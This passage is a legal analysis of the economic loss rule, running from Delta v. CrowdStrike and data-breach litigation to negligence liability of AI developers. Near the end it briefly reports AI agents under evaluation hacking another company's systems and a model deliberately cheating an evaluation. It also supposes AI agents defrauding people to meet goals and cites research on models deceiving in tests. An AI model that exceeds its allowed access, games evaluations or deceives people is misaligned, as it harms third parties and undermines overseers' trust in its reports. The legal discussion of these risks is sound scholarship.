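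This is why customers so often plead gross negligence and fraud after a software failure, though those claims do not always succeed. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems*, a 2012 case that Liu discussed, a California appeals court agreed that a limitation clause could not block a fraud claim, but it rejected the fraud claim under the economic loss rule because the plaintiff had not shown a tort independent of the breach of contract. A plaintiff in that position needs both an independent duty and a kind of fault that the limitation clause cannot cover.

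### Delta v. CrowdStrike

All of these issues came up after the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to Falcon, its security software, on July 19, 2024. More than eight million Windows computers crashed. Falcon works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole computer. Delta Air Lines (2024) alleged in a complaint filed in Georgia that the certified software defined 20 data fields and that the update added a 21st, which sent the program to memory it had no permission to read. Many computers crashed again at each restart, and staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time.

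Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. Stempel, a Reuters journalist, reported the calculation as $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, minus $50 million saved on fuel.

The two companies' subscription agreement took effect on June 30, 2022. CrowdStrike promised "thorough and workmanlike" service and promised not to introduce any unauthorized "back door" into Delta's systems. The agreement also limited liability and excluded indirect, incidental, punitive and consequential damages. A lawyer for CrowdStrike put its liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). If that is right, Delta could recover less than 2% of the $500 million it says it lost.

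Only one of Delta Air Lines' nine counts against CrowdStrike was for breach of contract. Another alleged gross negligence, which under Georgia law means failing to use even slight diligence. Delta said that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault, and that CrowdStrike sent the update to everyone at once with no way to reverse it, including customers like Delta that had not enabled automatic updates. In several counts, Delta described its computers, programs and data as damaged property, which would take its losses outside the economic loss rule if a court agreed.

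CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the rule "specifically precludes" Delta's tort claims for economic damages, NBC Philadelphia reported. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court ruled on May 16, 2025.

| Delta's claim | Result of the order |
|---|---|
| Computer trespass | Proceeds |
| Trespass to personal property | Proceeds |
| Breach of contract | Proceeds |
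| Fraud | Proceeds in part; the judge rejected claims over statements made before June 30, 2022 |
| Strict product liability | Delta had withdrawn it |
| Gross negligence | Proceeds |
| Deceptive business practices | Delta had withdrawn it |
| Attorneys' fees and punitive damages | Depend on the other claims |

Press accounts disagree mainly about the fraud claims. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reported that Ellerbe dismissed them outright, while ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* (2025) reported that she dismissed only portions of them because of limits in the contract. The second account fits her words better. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025), she wrote that Delta had failed to state a claim for "any alleged misrepresentations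 prior to June 30, 2022". That wording does not cover the false statements Delta alleged were made when it renewed the service in 2023 and 2024.

Ellerbe sided with CrowdStrike on the economic loss rule itself. According to Transportation Today, she found Delta's general arguments against the rule unpersuasive and said that Delta's position "would eviscerate" it. Delta had argued that applying the rule would defeat the parties' intent. She answered that both were sophisticated businesses and could have written their contract to avoid the rule.

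The computer trespass claim probably survived because it rests on a duty independent of the contract. A Georgia statute forbids anyone, customer or stranger, from knowingly interfering with a computer without authority, and Ellerbe found that Delta had adequately alleged a knowing, unauthorized intrusion. CrowdStrike says the subscription agreement authorized its updates, so even this claim may depend on the contract.

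The survival of the gross negligence claim is harder to explain, since CrowdStrike had reason to test software for Delta's computers only because Delta was a customer. The early stage of the case probably helped. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation about testing one computer and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong", which she found enough under the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss.

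Delta's property argument remains plausible. Delta bought Windows and Falcon from different companies, so its computers look more like other property than the trucking company's disk drive did. CrowdStrike could answer that the computers worked again once staff removed a file, and that a buyer of security software with kernel access can foresee a crash. If Delta won this point, the cost of its canceled flights would count as economic loss resulting from property damage, which tort law normally compensates.

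Delta would still have to overcome the cap on CrowdStrike's liability. In *Peck v. Rollins Protective Services* (1988), which Liu quotes, a Georgia appeals court held that a clause limiting liability for negligence does not limit liability for "wilful and wanton conduct". Georgia courts have generally held the same for gross negligence. CrowdStrike filed its own suit in federal court and, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, asked the court to declare that its liability was limited and that it had not committed gross negligence or willful misconduct. Delta's best route to full damages is therefore to find evidence of what CrowdStrike's staff knew about the risks of releasing updates this way, and the May 2025 order allowed it to seek that evidence in discovery.

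Blackmun assumed that commercial buyers can insure these losses. In July 2026 a cyber insurer told an Illinois federal court that it owed United Airlines nothing for the same outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer argued that third parties had already compensated United in full, which does not suggest that outage losses are uninsurable.

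A trial judge dismissed the passengers' separate suit against CrowdStrike as preempted, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed in May. In Delta's own case, no reported ruling by early December 2026 had decided whether the cap applies to the surviving tort claims.

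## How the economic loss rule has decided data-breach suits

Unlike Delta, which could sue on a contract, people whose personal data is stolen from a company often have no written contract covering data security, and some have never dealt with the company at all. They usually sue for negligence. LaBranche (2021), in *The Economic Loss Doctrine & Data Breach Litigation*, cites a law firm's survey that found negligence claims in more than 90% of data-breach class-action complaints in both 2017 and 2018. Because a breach rarely injures anyone physically, these suits are the largest test so far of whether negligence law covers financial harm from careless handling of computer systems. The results vary widely from state to state.

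### Who pays when thieves copy a card number

Many of the leading decisions concern payment cards. The judges in the Seventh Circuit's *Community Bank of Trenton, et al v. Schnuck Markets, Incorporated* (2018) described how an ordinary purchase works:

1. A customer pays by card, and the merchant's system reads the card's data.
2. The merchant sends the data, usually through a processing company, to its own bank, called the acquiring bank.
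3. The acquiring bank asks the customer's bank, called the issuing bank, to approve the purchase. The request travels through a card network such as Visa or MasterCard.
4. The issuing bank approves and pays the acquiring bank, minus fees.

When a thief uses a stolen card number, the issuing bank pays, at least at first. Federal law limits what the cardholder owes, and Visa and MasterCard require issuing banks to charge nothing to customers who report the fraud in time. The bank also has to replace the cards. After a breach at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, one Pennsylvania credit union spent about $98,000 replacing 20,029 cards.

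The breached merchant usually has no contract with the issuing bank, but both are linked by contract to the card network, the merchant through its acquiring bank. Those contracts require the merchant to follow the industry's data-security standard, PCI DSS. They also let the network charge the merchant's side after a breach and pass some of the money to issuing banks. An issuing bank that thinks it got too little needs another claim against the merchant, and negligence is the obvious one.

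### Four suits by issuing banks

Four federal appeals courts have ruled on such claims, each applying state law.

| Company with the breach | Court and year | State law | Negligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJ's Wholesale Club, retailer | Third Circuit, 2008 | Pennsylvania | Dismissed |
| TJX, retailer | First Circuit, 2009 | Massachusetts | Dismissed |
| Heartland, card processor | Fifth Circuit, 2013 | New Jersey | Allowed to continue |
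| Schnucks, grocery chain | Seventh Circuit, 2018 | Illinois and Missouri | Dismissed |

BJ's had kept cardholders' data after their purchases, against the card network's rules. The issuing banks argued that their losses were foreseeable, and that they had lost property because the canceled cards were useless. McKee (2008), writing for the Third Circuit in *Sovereign Bank v. BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc.*, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that if the cost of replacing a card were property damage, any financial loss could qualify, and Pennsylvania's economic loss rule would bar few claims. But the court revived one issuing bank's claim that it was the intended beneficiary of a contract between other members of the payment chain.

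In the TJX case, hackers had accessed more than 45 million customer accounts. The First Circuit accepted that data can have value and that its owner can lose that value, but, as Sharkey recounts, the court still required physical destruction of property. Massachusetts's highest court took the same position later that year in a suit that credit unions brought against BJ's.

Heartland's breach exposed 130 million card numbers, according to Orrick's *Fifth Circuit Restores Negligence Claim in Data Breach Case* (2013). Both sides agreed that Texas law would defeat the banks' claim, so they disputed whether New Jersey law applied and what it allowed. Garza (2013), in *Lone Star National Bank, N.A. v. Heartland Payment Systems, Inc*, used the "identifiable class" test that New Jersey had adopted in the case of the airline evacuated after the rail-yard fire. Heartland sent card data to these banks,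 so it could foresee which banks would lose money, roughly how many, and how. Garza also could not tell from the record whether the card networks' rules gave the banks any compensation for Heartland's negligence. The ruling only let the case continue, and left open whether New Jersey law applied.

Hackers collected card data from 79 of the Schnucks chain's 100 stores for about four months, putting some 2.4 million cards at risk. The banks estimated that more than 300,000 of those were exposed between the day Schnucks learned of the breach and the day it told the public. The Seventh Circuit judges knew more about the contracts in this case, and they predicted that the highest courts of Illinois and Missouri would reject the banks' claim. They reasoned that the banks and Schnucks had all joined the card system voluntarily, and so had accepted some risk of incomplete reimbursement. The judges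 declined to look at how much the system paid, because they thought the existence of a contractual remedy was enough.

The amounts suggest the judges should have examined whether the card networks' reimbursement system was adequate. The networks charged Schnucks a little over $1.5 million, which it later split with its processor and acquiring bank. The banks put the losses of their proposed class in the tens of millions. If that estimate was roughly right, the networks collected less than a tenth of the loss. But the judges said, fairly, that the banks had made no effort to explain why the system was inadequate.

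According to Alston & Bird (2018), a Colorado federal court reached the same result in a credit union's suit against the restaurant chain Noodles & Company, also relying on the interrelated contracts among members of the card system.

### Strangers or contracting parties?

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that these cases fall between the stranger and contract versions of the economic loss rule. An issuing bank has no contract with the merchant, but the two are hardly strangers, since both belong to the same network. She thinks a judge's choice of version can matter more than whether the state follows New York's rule or New Jersey's.

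Heartland's case is her best example. The trial judge agreed that the banks were foreseeable victims under New Jersey's test but dismissed their claim because they had joined a network with its own rules for compensating members. Garza applied the same state law to the same facts, but started from the version of the rule for strangers and reversed.

Sharkey wants judges to start with the contracts. A plaintiff could still win in tort by showing that the contracts leave significant costs on outsiders, and the court would then hold liable whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. The Seventh Circuit adopted this framework in the Schnucks case, citing her article. It distinguished companies that collect sensitive data without taking part in customers' or banks' transactions, such as the credit bureau Equifax.

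Sharkey sees a compelling argument, based on network effects, for tort liability even within the card system. A payment network is only about as secure as its weakest member. A merchant that skimps on security keeps the savings, while issuing banks across the country bear much of the loss from a breach. Monitoring thousands of merchants or renegotiating their security terms would be expensive for each bank, and an outside processor may have no contract with most of the network. A negligence rule would make the careless member pay and give its insurer a reason to demand better security.

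The usual reply is that the contracts already give businesses that handle card data a reason to protect it. The Schnucks judges reasoned that merchants and acquiring banks have this incentive because they pay for breaches through the reimbursement process. Issuing banks also earn fees on card purchases, which may compensate them for some fraud. The legal scholars Richard Epstein and Thomas Brown add that merchants might stop taking cards or insist on lower fees if they had to pay more after breaches.

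For banks, the reply is persuasive if the network's payments are more than token, but none of the four appeals courts measured them. It is much weaker for cardholders, who have no say in the network's rules, and it does not apply to people whose employer loses their Social Security numbers.

### When the victims are individuals

Thieves stole the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and used the data to file fraudulent tax returns. UPMC had required the employees to provide this information as a condition of their jobs. The employees alleged that it had failed to encrypt the data properly or set up adequate firewalls.

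The trial judge dismissed their negligence claim. He expected that a duty to protect data would bring "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits", saw no accepted standard for judging a company's security, and pointed out that hacked companies are victims too. An appeals panel affirmed 2–1.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed. Baer (2018), in *Dittman v. UPMC*, first found that UPMC owed the employees a duty of care. He applied the existing duty of anyone who acts to take reasonable care not to create unreasonable risks for others. UPMC had acted by collecting the data and storing it on a system connected to the internet. The thieves' crime did not excuse UPMC, because theft was the risk that poor security created.

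UPMC argued that Pennsylvania's economic loss rule barred negligence claims for purely financial loss, with a narrow exception for professional advice. Baer held that the rule depends on the source of the duty, not the kind of loss. A plaintiff must sue on the contract if the duty comes only from the contract, but can sue for negligence and recover purely financial losses if the duty exists independently, as he thought UPMC's did. He took this test from a 2005 Pennsylvania decision about an architect's faulty plans, in which the court had borrowed it from South Carolina.

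The test works well for separating tort from contract, but it does not resolve the worry about strangers. When courts apply the rule to strangers, they are deciding whether the defendant owed any duty to prevent financial loss. Saying that the rule does not apply because a duty exists apart from the contract assumes the answer. Taken literally, Baer's reasoning could support a claim by a shop that loses customers after someone else's accident. He avoided this by leaving in place an older Pennsylvania decision against factory workers who lost wages after a train derailment, on the ground that they were suing over a relationship with their employer that the railroad knew nothing about.

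Chief Justice Saylor (2018), writing separately in *Dittman*, made a similar objection. He agreed that the employees' claim should proceed, but called it imprudent to remove the rule from tort law whenever a duty looks independent of a contract. He would have relied on the special relationship between an employer and the employees who must give it confidential data, and allowed them to recover at least "mitigation damages", the cost of reasonable efforts to limit the harm. His approach would give the UPMC employees a claim without deciding claims by shops or factory workers.

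Ropes & Gray (2019) called *Dittman* the first state supreme court decision to formally recognize an employer's duty of this kind. The decision also showed that federal predictions of state law can be wrong. Two years earlier, the Third Circuit had held that Pennsylvania's rule barred a claim by victims of a breach at a benefits company, where thieves also used the stolen data to file false tax returns, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Pennsylvania’s economic loss doctrine bars tort claims*. Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court’s Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach* concluded that the rule no longer significantly limits suits over employee data under Pennsylvania law. Baer's holding covers only employers, but his reasoning about collecting and storing data seems to cover stores and hospitals as well.

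Illinois courts began from the opposite position. In *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), a mailing had disclosed the Social Security numbers and other details of more than 1,700 former school employees. The appeals court refused to recognize a common-law duty to protect the information because the legislature had required only that organizations notify people after a breach. UPMC made the same argument from Pennsylvania's notification law, but Baer rejected it because a law about what to do after a breach does not settle whether a company had to take care beforehand.

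*Cooney* concerned duty in general and did not mention the economic loss rule. The Schnucks judges relied on it to find no duty, and added that Illinois's economic loss rule would defeat the claim even if a duty existed. Since then, Illinois law has moved toward Pennsylvania's. The legislature amended its statute, effective 2017, to require reasonable security measures. In *Flores v. Aon* (2023), an Illinois appeals court relied on that change to let breach victims sue for negligence.

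In 2013 hackers stole data on an estimated 110 million customers of the retailer Target. In the resulting litigation, a federal judge in Minnesota applied the laws of many states, so whether the economic loss rule barred a customer's negligence claim depended on where the customer lived. The judge dismissed the negligence claims of customers from Alaska, California, Illinois, Iowa and Massachusetts under the rule. Customers from New York, New Hampshire, Idaho and the District of Columbia could continue because those jurisdictions recognize exceptions for special relationships or independent duties. Target did not raise the rule for eight other states, where it applies only between contracting parties.

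### Other ways past the rule

Because negligence claims are so uncertain, plaintiffs add other claims. A customer can argue that a store that accepts a card impliedly promises to protect the card's data. The economic loss rule does not bar this claim because it is based on contract. The First Circuit accepted the argument under Maine law in a 2011 suit against the grocery chain Hannaford, and let customers recover reasonable costs of limiting the damage. The Seventh Circuit saw no basis for extending the implied promise to the customer's bank.

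The special-relationship exception has helped some plaintiffs, like Target's New York customers, but judges apply it unevenly. In 2014 a California federal judge held that Sony owed PlayStation users a duty to provide reasonable network security, independent of its user agreement. The judge still dismissed their negligence claim because they had only an ordinary consumer relationship with Sony. Sharkey finds it hard to see how a court can recognize an independent duty and then deny recovery for lack of a special relationship. In another California case, a company sued its former chief technology officer after a cyberattack shut down its systems for a month. The judge let a professional negligence claim go to a jury, although no earlier decision had treated IT staff as professionals for this purpose.

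Misleading statements about security can also support a claim. After hackers accessed the data of 24 million customers of Zappos, an online shoe seller, a Nevada federal judge thought the economic loss rule would bar the customers' negligence claims. But the website had assured customers that their data was safe, so the judge let them amend their complaint to allege negligent misrepresentation. A similar claim by the banks suing TJX survived, although the First Circuit described it as "on life support."

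State laws against unfair business practices let some victims sue without showing that the company owed them a common-law duty. The banks suing Schnucks tried this under an Illinois statute, alleging that the chain had attracted customers by spending less on security than its competitors. The court rejected the theory because the banks could not identify any deceptive statement about security. A better claim might have been that Schnucks waited too long to announce the breach, since Illinois treats a violation of its notification law as an unlawful practice. The court refused to consider that claim because the banks had not properly raised it in the trial court.

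Plaintiffs can also plead negligence per se, which uses a statute as the standard of care, but they need a statute that requires data security. The banks that sued Schnucks had only the industry's PCI DSS standard, and neither Illinois nor Missouri accepts an industry custom as a substitute for a statute. The banks that sued Target could cite a Minnesota law on storing card data, and their negligence per se claim survived.

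### Standing and the record of outcomes

Many data-breach suits fail in federal court for lack of standing, which is a separate issue from the economic loss rule. Standing requires a concrete injury, and people whose stolen data has not yet been used may not have one. For years the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether an increased risk of identity theft is enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself support a federal suit for damages. Issuing banks rarely have this problem, because they have already paid for the fraud.

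A dismissal under the economic loss rule rejects the claim itself, whereas a dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the claim is valid. After a standing dismissal, the victim may be able to sue in state court, or sue again once a thief uses the data.

Of the sixteen named plaintiffs who sued the grocery company SuperValu over a 2014 data breach, only David Holmes alleged that anyone had misused his data (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2018). An appeals court held that the other fifteen lacked standing. Holmes could stay in federal court, but the district judge then dismissed his claims as legally invalid. Faegre Drinker's *Data Breach Class Action Dismissal Shows Two Grounds for Dismissing Data Breach* (2018) recommended that companies challenge both standing and the validity of the claims.

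In an Illinois federal court, a victim who has lost no money may therefore lack standing, while one who has lost money has standing but may see the judge reject the negligence claim because the loss is only financial. A federal judge in Illinois applied the economic loss rule this way in 2011 to customers of the craft chain Michaels.

There is little systematic evidence on how these suits end. In a 2014 study that Sharkey discusses, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined 164 federal data-breach suits with known outcomes and found that 86 (52%) had settled. They also found that only 3.7% of breaches led to a federal suit, though the true rate of litigation is probably higher because they collected the cases by hand and left out state courts. They did not break down outcomes by state, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how many cases the economic loss rule ended.

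A settlement may be worth little to each victim. Target paid $10 million to settle with its customers, about nine cents for each of the 110 million people affected, and the judge called the customers' legal claims "tenuous." Target also settled with financial institutions for $39 million and with Visa for another $67 million.

### What legislatures did

Every state now requires companies to notify people of a breach, but notice alone does not compensate them for their losses. Minnesota's 2007 Plastic Card Security Act goes further. It lets a business keep a card's security data for at most 48 hours after the bank approves a purchase. A business that breaks this rule and then has a breach must reimburse issuing banks for their reasonable costs. The judge in the Target banks' suit also relied on the act to recognize a common-law duty to protect card data. Target could not invoke the economic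 loss rule in that suit because a Minnesota statute confines the rule to product cases.

Washington makes careless processors and businesses liable to financial institutions for the cost of reissuing cards to Washington residents, "even if the financial institution has not suffered a physical injury." A company is exempt if it was certified as compliant with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, at the time of the breach. Nevada requires companies that take cards to follow PCI DSS, but does not expressly let anyone sue if they don't.

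These statutes mainly protect banks. California's consumer privacy law lets individuals sue a business when someone steals certain kinds of their unencrypted personal data because the business failed to maintain reasonable security. A consumer can recover actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. California adjusts the fixed sum for inflation every two years. It was originally $100 to $750 per person per incident and has been $107 to $799 since January 2025. Consumers who want the fixed sum must first give the business 30 days to cure the violation, though improving security after a breach does not count as a cure.

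The fixed sum avoids the economic loss rule because a consumer does not have to prove any loss. If a company carelessly exposed the covered data of one million Californians, it could owe them between $107 million and $799 million.

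## Which AI harms the economic loss rule would leave without a remedy

Courts have decided few suits over AI systems, so any prediction of how the economic loss rule would apply has to rest on cases about ships, gas leaks, software and stolen data. The table gives the likely result when someone sues an AI developer for negligence in a state that follows the majority rule. It assumes that the plaintiff has no contract with the developer and that no statute allows the claim.

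| Harm | Does the developer owe a duty of care? |
|---|---|
| Bodily injury or death | Yes, if the harm was foreseeable |
| Damage to the plaintiff's physical property | Yes, if the harm was foreseeable |
| Emotional distress alone | Rarely |
| Outage or cyberattack | Only to those whose own property it damages |
| Bad financial or legal output | Rarely; invited reliance is the main exception |
| Fraud by an AI agent | No, on the orthodox view |

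### Bodily injury and death

The economic loss rule does not affect people an AI system has physically injured. In California, for example, courts presume a duty of care when careless conduct causes bodily injury. Close relatives can also recover some purely financial losses that result from another person's death, such as a child's loss of a parent's support, because every state has a wrongful-death statute that allows these claims.

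In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, cites the order as early evidence that plaintiffs in such cases can find enough proof of carelessness to reach a jury. An appeals court will probably never review the order, because a January 2026 settlement covered Garcia's suit and four related ones in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

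The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Raine* is still pending, and no ruling on OpenAI's duty of care had been reported by early December 2026.

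OpenAI can contest these suits on other grounds. In a federal suit in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge who agreed would dismiss the case for lack of duty because OpenAI could not foresee the crime, regardless of the kind of loss.

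### Damaged property

Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a smart home, malfunctions, and burns the house down. The homeowner could sue the developer for the loss of the house and for the cost of living elsewhere, because that cost results from damage to the homeowner's own property. But under the product version of the rule, most states would leave recovery of the price of the assistant itself to contract law.

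Deleted files are a harder case. Suppose an AI coding agent erases a company's customer records while the hardware keeps working. The rulings on TJX's data breach and the trucking company's failed disk drive did not treat lost data as damage to other property, so judges who followed them would probably class this loss as purely economic.

### Emotional distress alone

Negligence law limits recovery for emotional distress much as it limits recovery for economic loss. Ramakrishnan's example is a chatbot that talks to a child in a highly sexualized way and causes severe distress. Courts recognize a duty to prevent distress only in narrow circumstances. They have allowed claims by people who saw a close relative killed, by people whom the careless act put in physical danger, and by a dead person's family against an undertaker who mishandled the burial, but the child belongs to none of these groups.

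The closest analogy is the relationship between a seller and a consumer, which courts have rarely found enough to create a duty to prevent emotional distress. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey appeals court held that a restaurant owed no such duty to vegetarians who ate its meat-filled food.

The coordinated ChatGPT cases may test this limit, because some plaintiffs allege psychological harm to themselves rather than a relative's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, filed three more negligence suits against OpenAI in October 2026 over a 15-year-old's death and other users' mental-health harms.

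A plaintiff who was also in physical danger has a better claim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a woman suing as Doe alleges that the chatbot worsened her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI did nothing after acknowledging that her report was serious. The stalker later faced felony charges, including assault with a deadly weapon. If Doe can show that he put her in physical danger, a judge is less likely to treat her harm as purely emotional.

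### Outages and cyberattacks

When an AI system destroys a company's servers, the company can sue the developer for the hardware and for the profit it loses until it replaces them. The company's customers generally cannot recover their own lost profits because, like the Porter Ranch businesses that sued the gas company, they have suffered no personal injury or property damage. They would have a better chance in New Jersey if the developer had particular reason to foresee harm to them as an identifiable class. In California, they could point out that Cuéllar left open how his reasoning applies in cyberspace.

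Even the company under attack may have no claim if nothing is physically damaged. Ramakrishnan describes a model that malfunctions by repeatedly entering a firm's online database. It destroys no data, but the firm spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. A human who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Ramakrishnan argues that tort law would give the firm no remedy, citing *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which the California Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over unwanted emails that had not damaged or impaired the company's computers.

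In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents under evaluation hacked into another company's systems, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

If a human thief uses a model to steal personal data, the people affected can sue the company that held the data, and in Pennsylvania they could rely on *Dittman*. But UPMC's duty in that case came from collecting and storing the data. The developer of the thief's model did neither, so *Dittman* is weak authority for suing the developer.

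### Bad advice

Whether a chatbot's careless advice supports a claim can depend on what the user loses by relying on it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a California suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Because she died, the economic loss rule does not apply. If a user lost her savings by following a chatbot's equally careless advice about selling shares, the rule would probably bar her claim.

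Her best argument would be invited reliance, as in the case of the public weighers who certified the weight of a buyer's beans, because the chatbot answers the person who will act on the answer. The developer would reply that it offers a general tool and has not undertaken to advise anyone about investments, and its terms of use may say the same. Users normally accept those terms, which would subject her claim to the contract rules and liability caps that limited Delta's options.

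The best-known AI suit over purely financial loss was brought by a third party rather than a user. Nippon Life, a US insurer, sued OpenAI in an Illinois federal court on March 4, 2026. According to its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her. With the chatbot's help, she then filed a motion to reopen the case, followed by dozens of other documents.

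Nippon Life says that responding cost it about $300,000. It seeks that sum and $10 million in punitive damages for interference with its settlement contract, abuse of the legal process, and practicing law without a license. It did not plead negligence, a claim that would have faced Illinois's economic loss rule, as the banks' claim did in the Schnucks case.

The economic loss rule does not bar intentional tort claims, but these require knowledge and intent. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have" the knowledge or intent needed for interference or for helping with an abuse of process. Nippon Life replies that the intent was OpenAI's own, shown by how it trained the model, and that OpenAI learned of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring systems. Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI described a model taking deliberate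 action to cheat an evaluation.

The licensing claim does not depend on intent in the same way, but it has a different weakness. Kalish points out that Nippon Life sued under a statute written for unlicensed individuals, even though Illinois has a separate 1917 law against corporations practicing law. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026, when Kalish was writing.

### Fraud and the "remedial black hole"

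People who lose money because of an AI system generally face the same difficulty as Nippon Life. As with the AI sales agent that cheats a consumer, there may be no person who had the intent that deceit requires, and the developer's carelessness breaches no duty that courts recognize.

Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". In another of his examples, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds an innocent person to do so. The developer failed to take reasonable care in building and releasing the model. He thinks it obvious that the developer should pay, but under *Ultramares* and *Robins* it would not have to.

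To show how few distinctions the doctrine makes, he imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts making apparently intelligent remarks about the market. A listener buys shares based on these remarks and loses money. The trader owes the listener nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. Under existing doctrine, the developer of the fraudulent model is in the same position as the trader.

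Non-financial harms can also go without a remedy. Ramakrishnan describes a "detention bot" that a shop uses to catch shoplifters, which malfunctions and locks in an innocent customer. False imprisonment is an intentional tort, and most courts do not recognize a duty to avoid carelessly imprisoning people.

### A duty modeled on crimes and intentional torts

The simplest fix would be a general duty not to carelessly cause distress or financial loss. Ramakrishnan rejects it as too broad. A general duty to prevent severe distress could make a developer liable for retiring a model, since some users described grief like that of losing a friend when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025. Extending the duty to financial loss in general would abolish the economic loss rule.

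He also rejects a general duty to avoid enabling fraud. If a programmer teaches a teenager to code and the teenager uses the skill to defraud people online, Ramakrishnan would let the victims sue the programmer only if the programmer had very strong and specific reason to expect the fraud. A general duty would routinely expose teachers to such suits.

His own proposal would require developers whose models act as agents to take reasonable care not to create and release a model whose behavior "would be intentionally tortious or criminal if conducted by a comparable human." The plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer was careless, for example because it never tested whether the model tended to lie to customers. Testing firms, data suppliers and cloud providers might owe a more limited duty, perhaps only to avoid gross negligence.

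Plaintiffs in four of the ChatGPT cases already use criminal law in a related way, alleging negligence per se based on a California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). They use the statute to define careless conduct in cases of death, where a duty of care is easier to establish, whereas Ramakrishnan would use criminal law to establish the duty itself.

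One of Ramakrishnan's four grounds is that many developers have promised governments to guard against models that behave in this way, so he argues that they should not be able to deny responsibility now. An ordinary argument of this type requires that the victims relied on the promises. The victims here probably didn't, but governments may have held back from regulating because of the promises. He compares this to the origins of product liability, which courts developed partly from promises that sellers implicitly made to buyers and later extended to everyone. The comparison is useful, but the argument doesn't apply to a developer that promised nothing, and it would give companies a reason to make fewer promises.

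Ramakrishnan also argues that courts have created new torts, such as invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress, when existing law was badly out of step with what most people think is right. He thinks a large majority would probably say that developers have a strong moral duty here, though he cites no survey.

Another ground for allowing recovery is dependence, because courts have been more willing to allow claims for financial loss when one party is especially vulnerable to the other. Someone who reasonably trusts a fraudulent model depends on the care its developer took and cannot inspect the model. This is a good argument for a consumer but a weaker one for a large company that could have checked the model's output.

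Finally, the developer made the agent and its tendency to do wrong, whereas the coding teacher did not make the teenager. This seems to be the strongest of the four grounds because it explains why AI developers should owe a duty that most other people do not.

### The New York precedent

Ramakrishnan draws support from New York, whose highest court is usually strict about economic loss. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), an investment bank's employee defrauded a third party, who sued the bank for negligent supervision. The Court of Appeals let the claim proceed although the loss was purely financial. The majority emphasized that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behavior that he was at special risk of committing fraud. Judge Singas noted in dissent that this was a textbook case of pure economic loss and that orthodox doctrine would bar the claim.

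The dissent helps Ramakrishnan's argument because it confirms that the majority allowed a claim the usual rule would have excluded. But the decision supports a narrower duty than the one he proposes. Negligent supervision is an established tort that covers people harmed by a company's employees, and an employer can watch or dismiss a suspect employee. The bank had also been warned about a specific man. A plaintiff relying on *Moore* would therefore want evidence that the developer's own tests had shown the model in question deceiving people. Ramakrishnan argues more broadly that the risk is foreseeable to every developer because researchers have already seen frontier models behave deceptively in tests.

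### Would the duty be unlimited?

Cardozo worried in *Ultramares* that one careless statement could pass through any number of hands. Ramakrishnan's duty addresses this worry fairly well for fraud, because the victim would have to prove every element of deceit, including reasonable reliance on what the model said. A supplier who lost a customer because the model bankrupted that customer could not sue. Total liability could still be enormous, since one model can talk to millions of people, but it would grow only with the number of people the model defrauded. Ramakrishnan is more hesitant about victims who relied on a model unreasonably, because of the risk of indeterminate liability.

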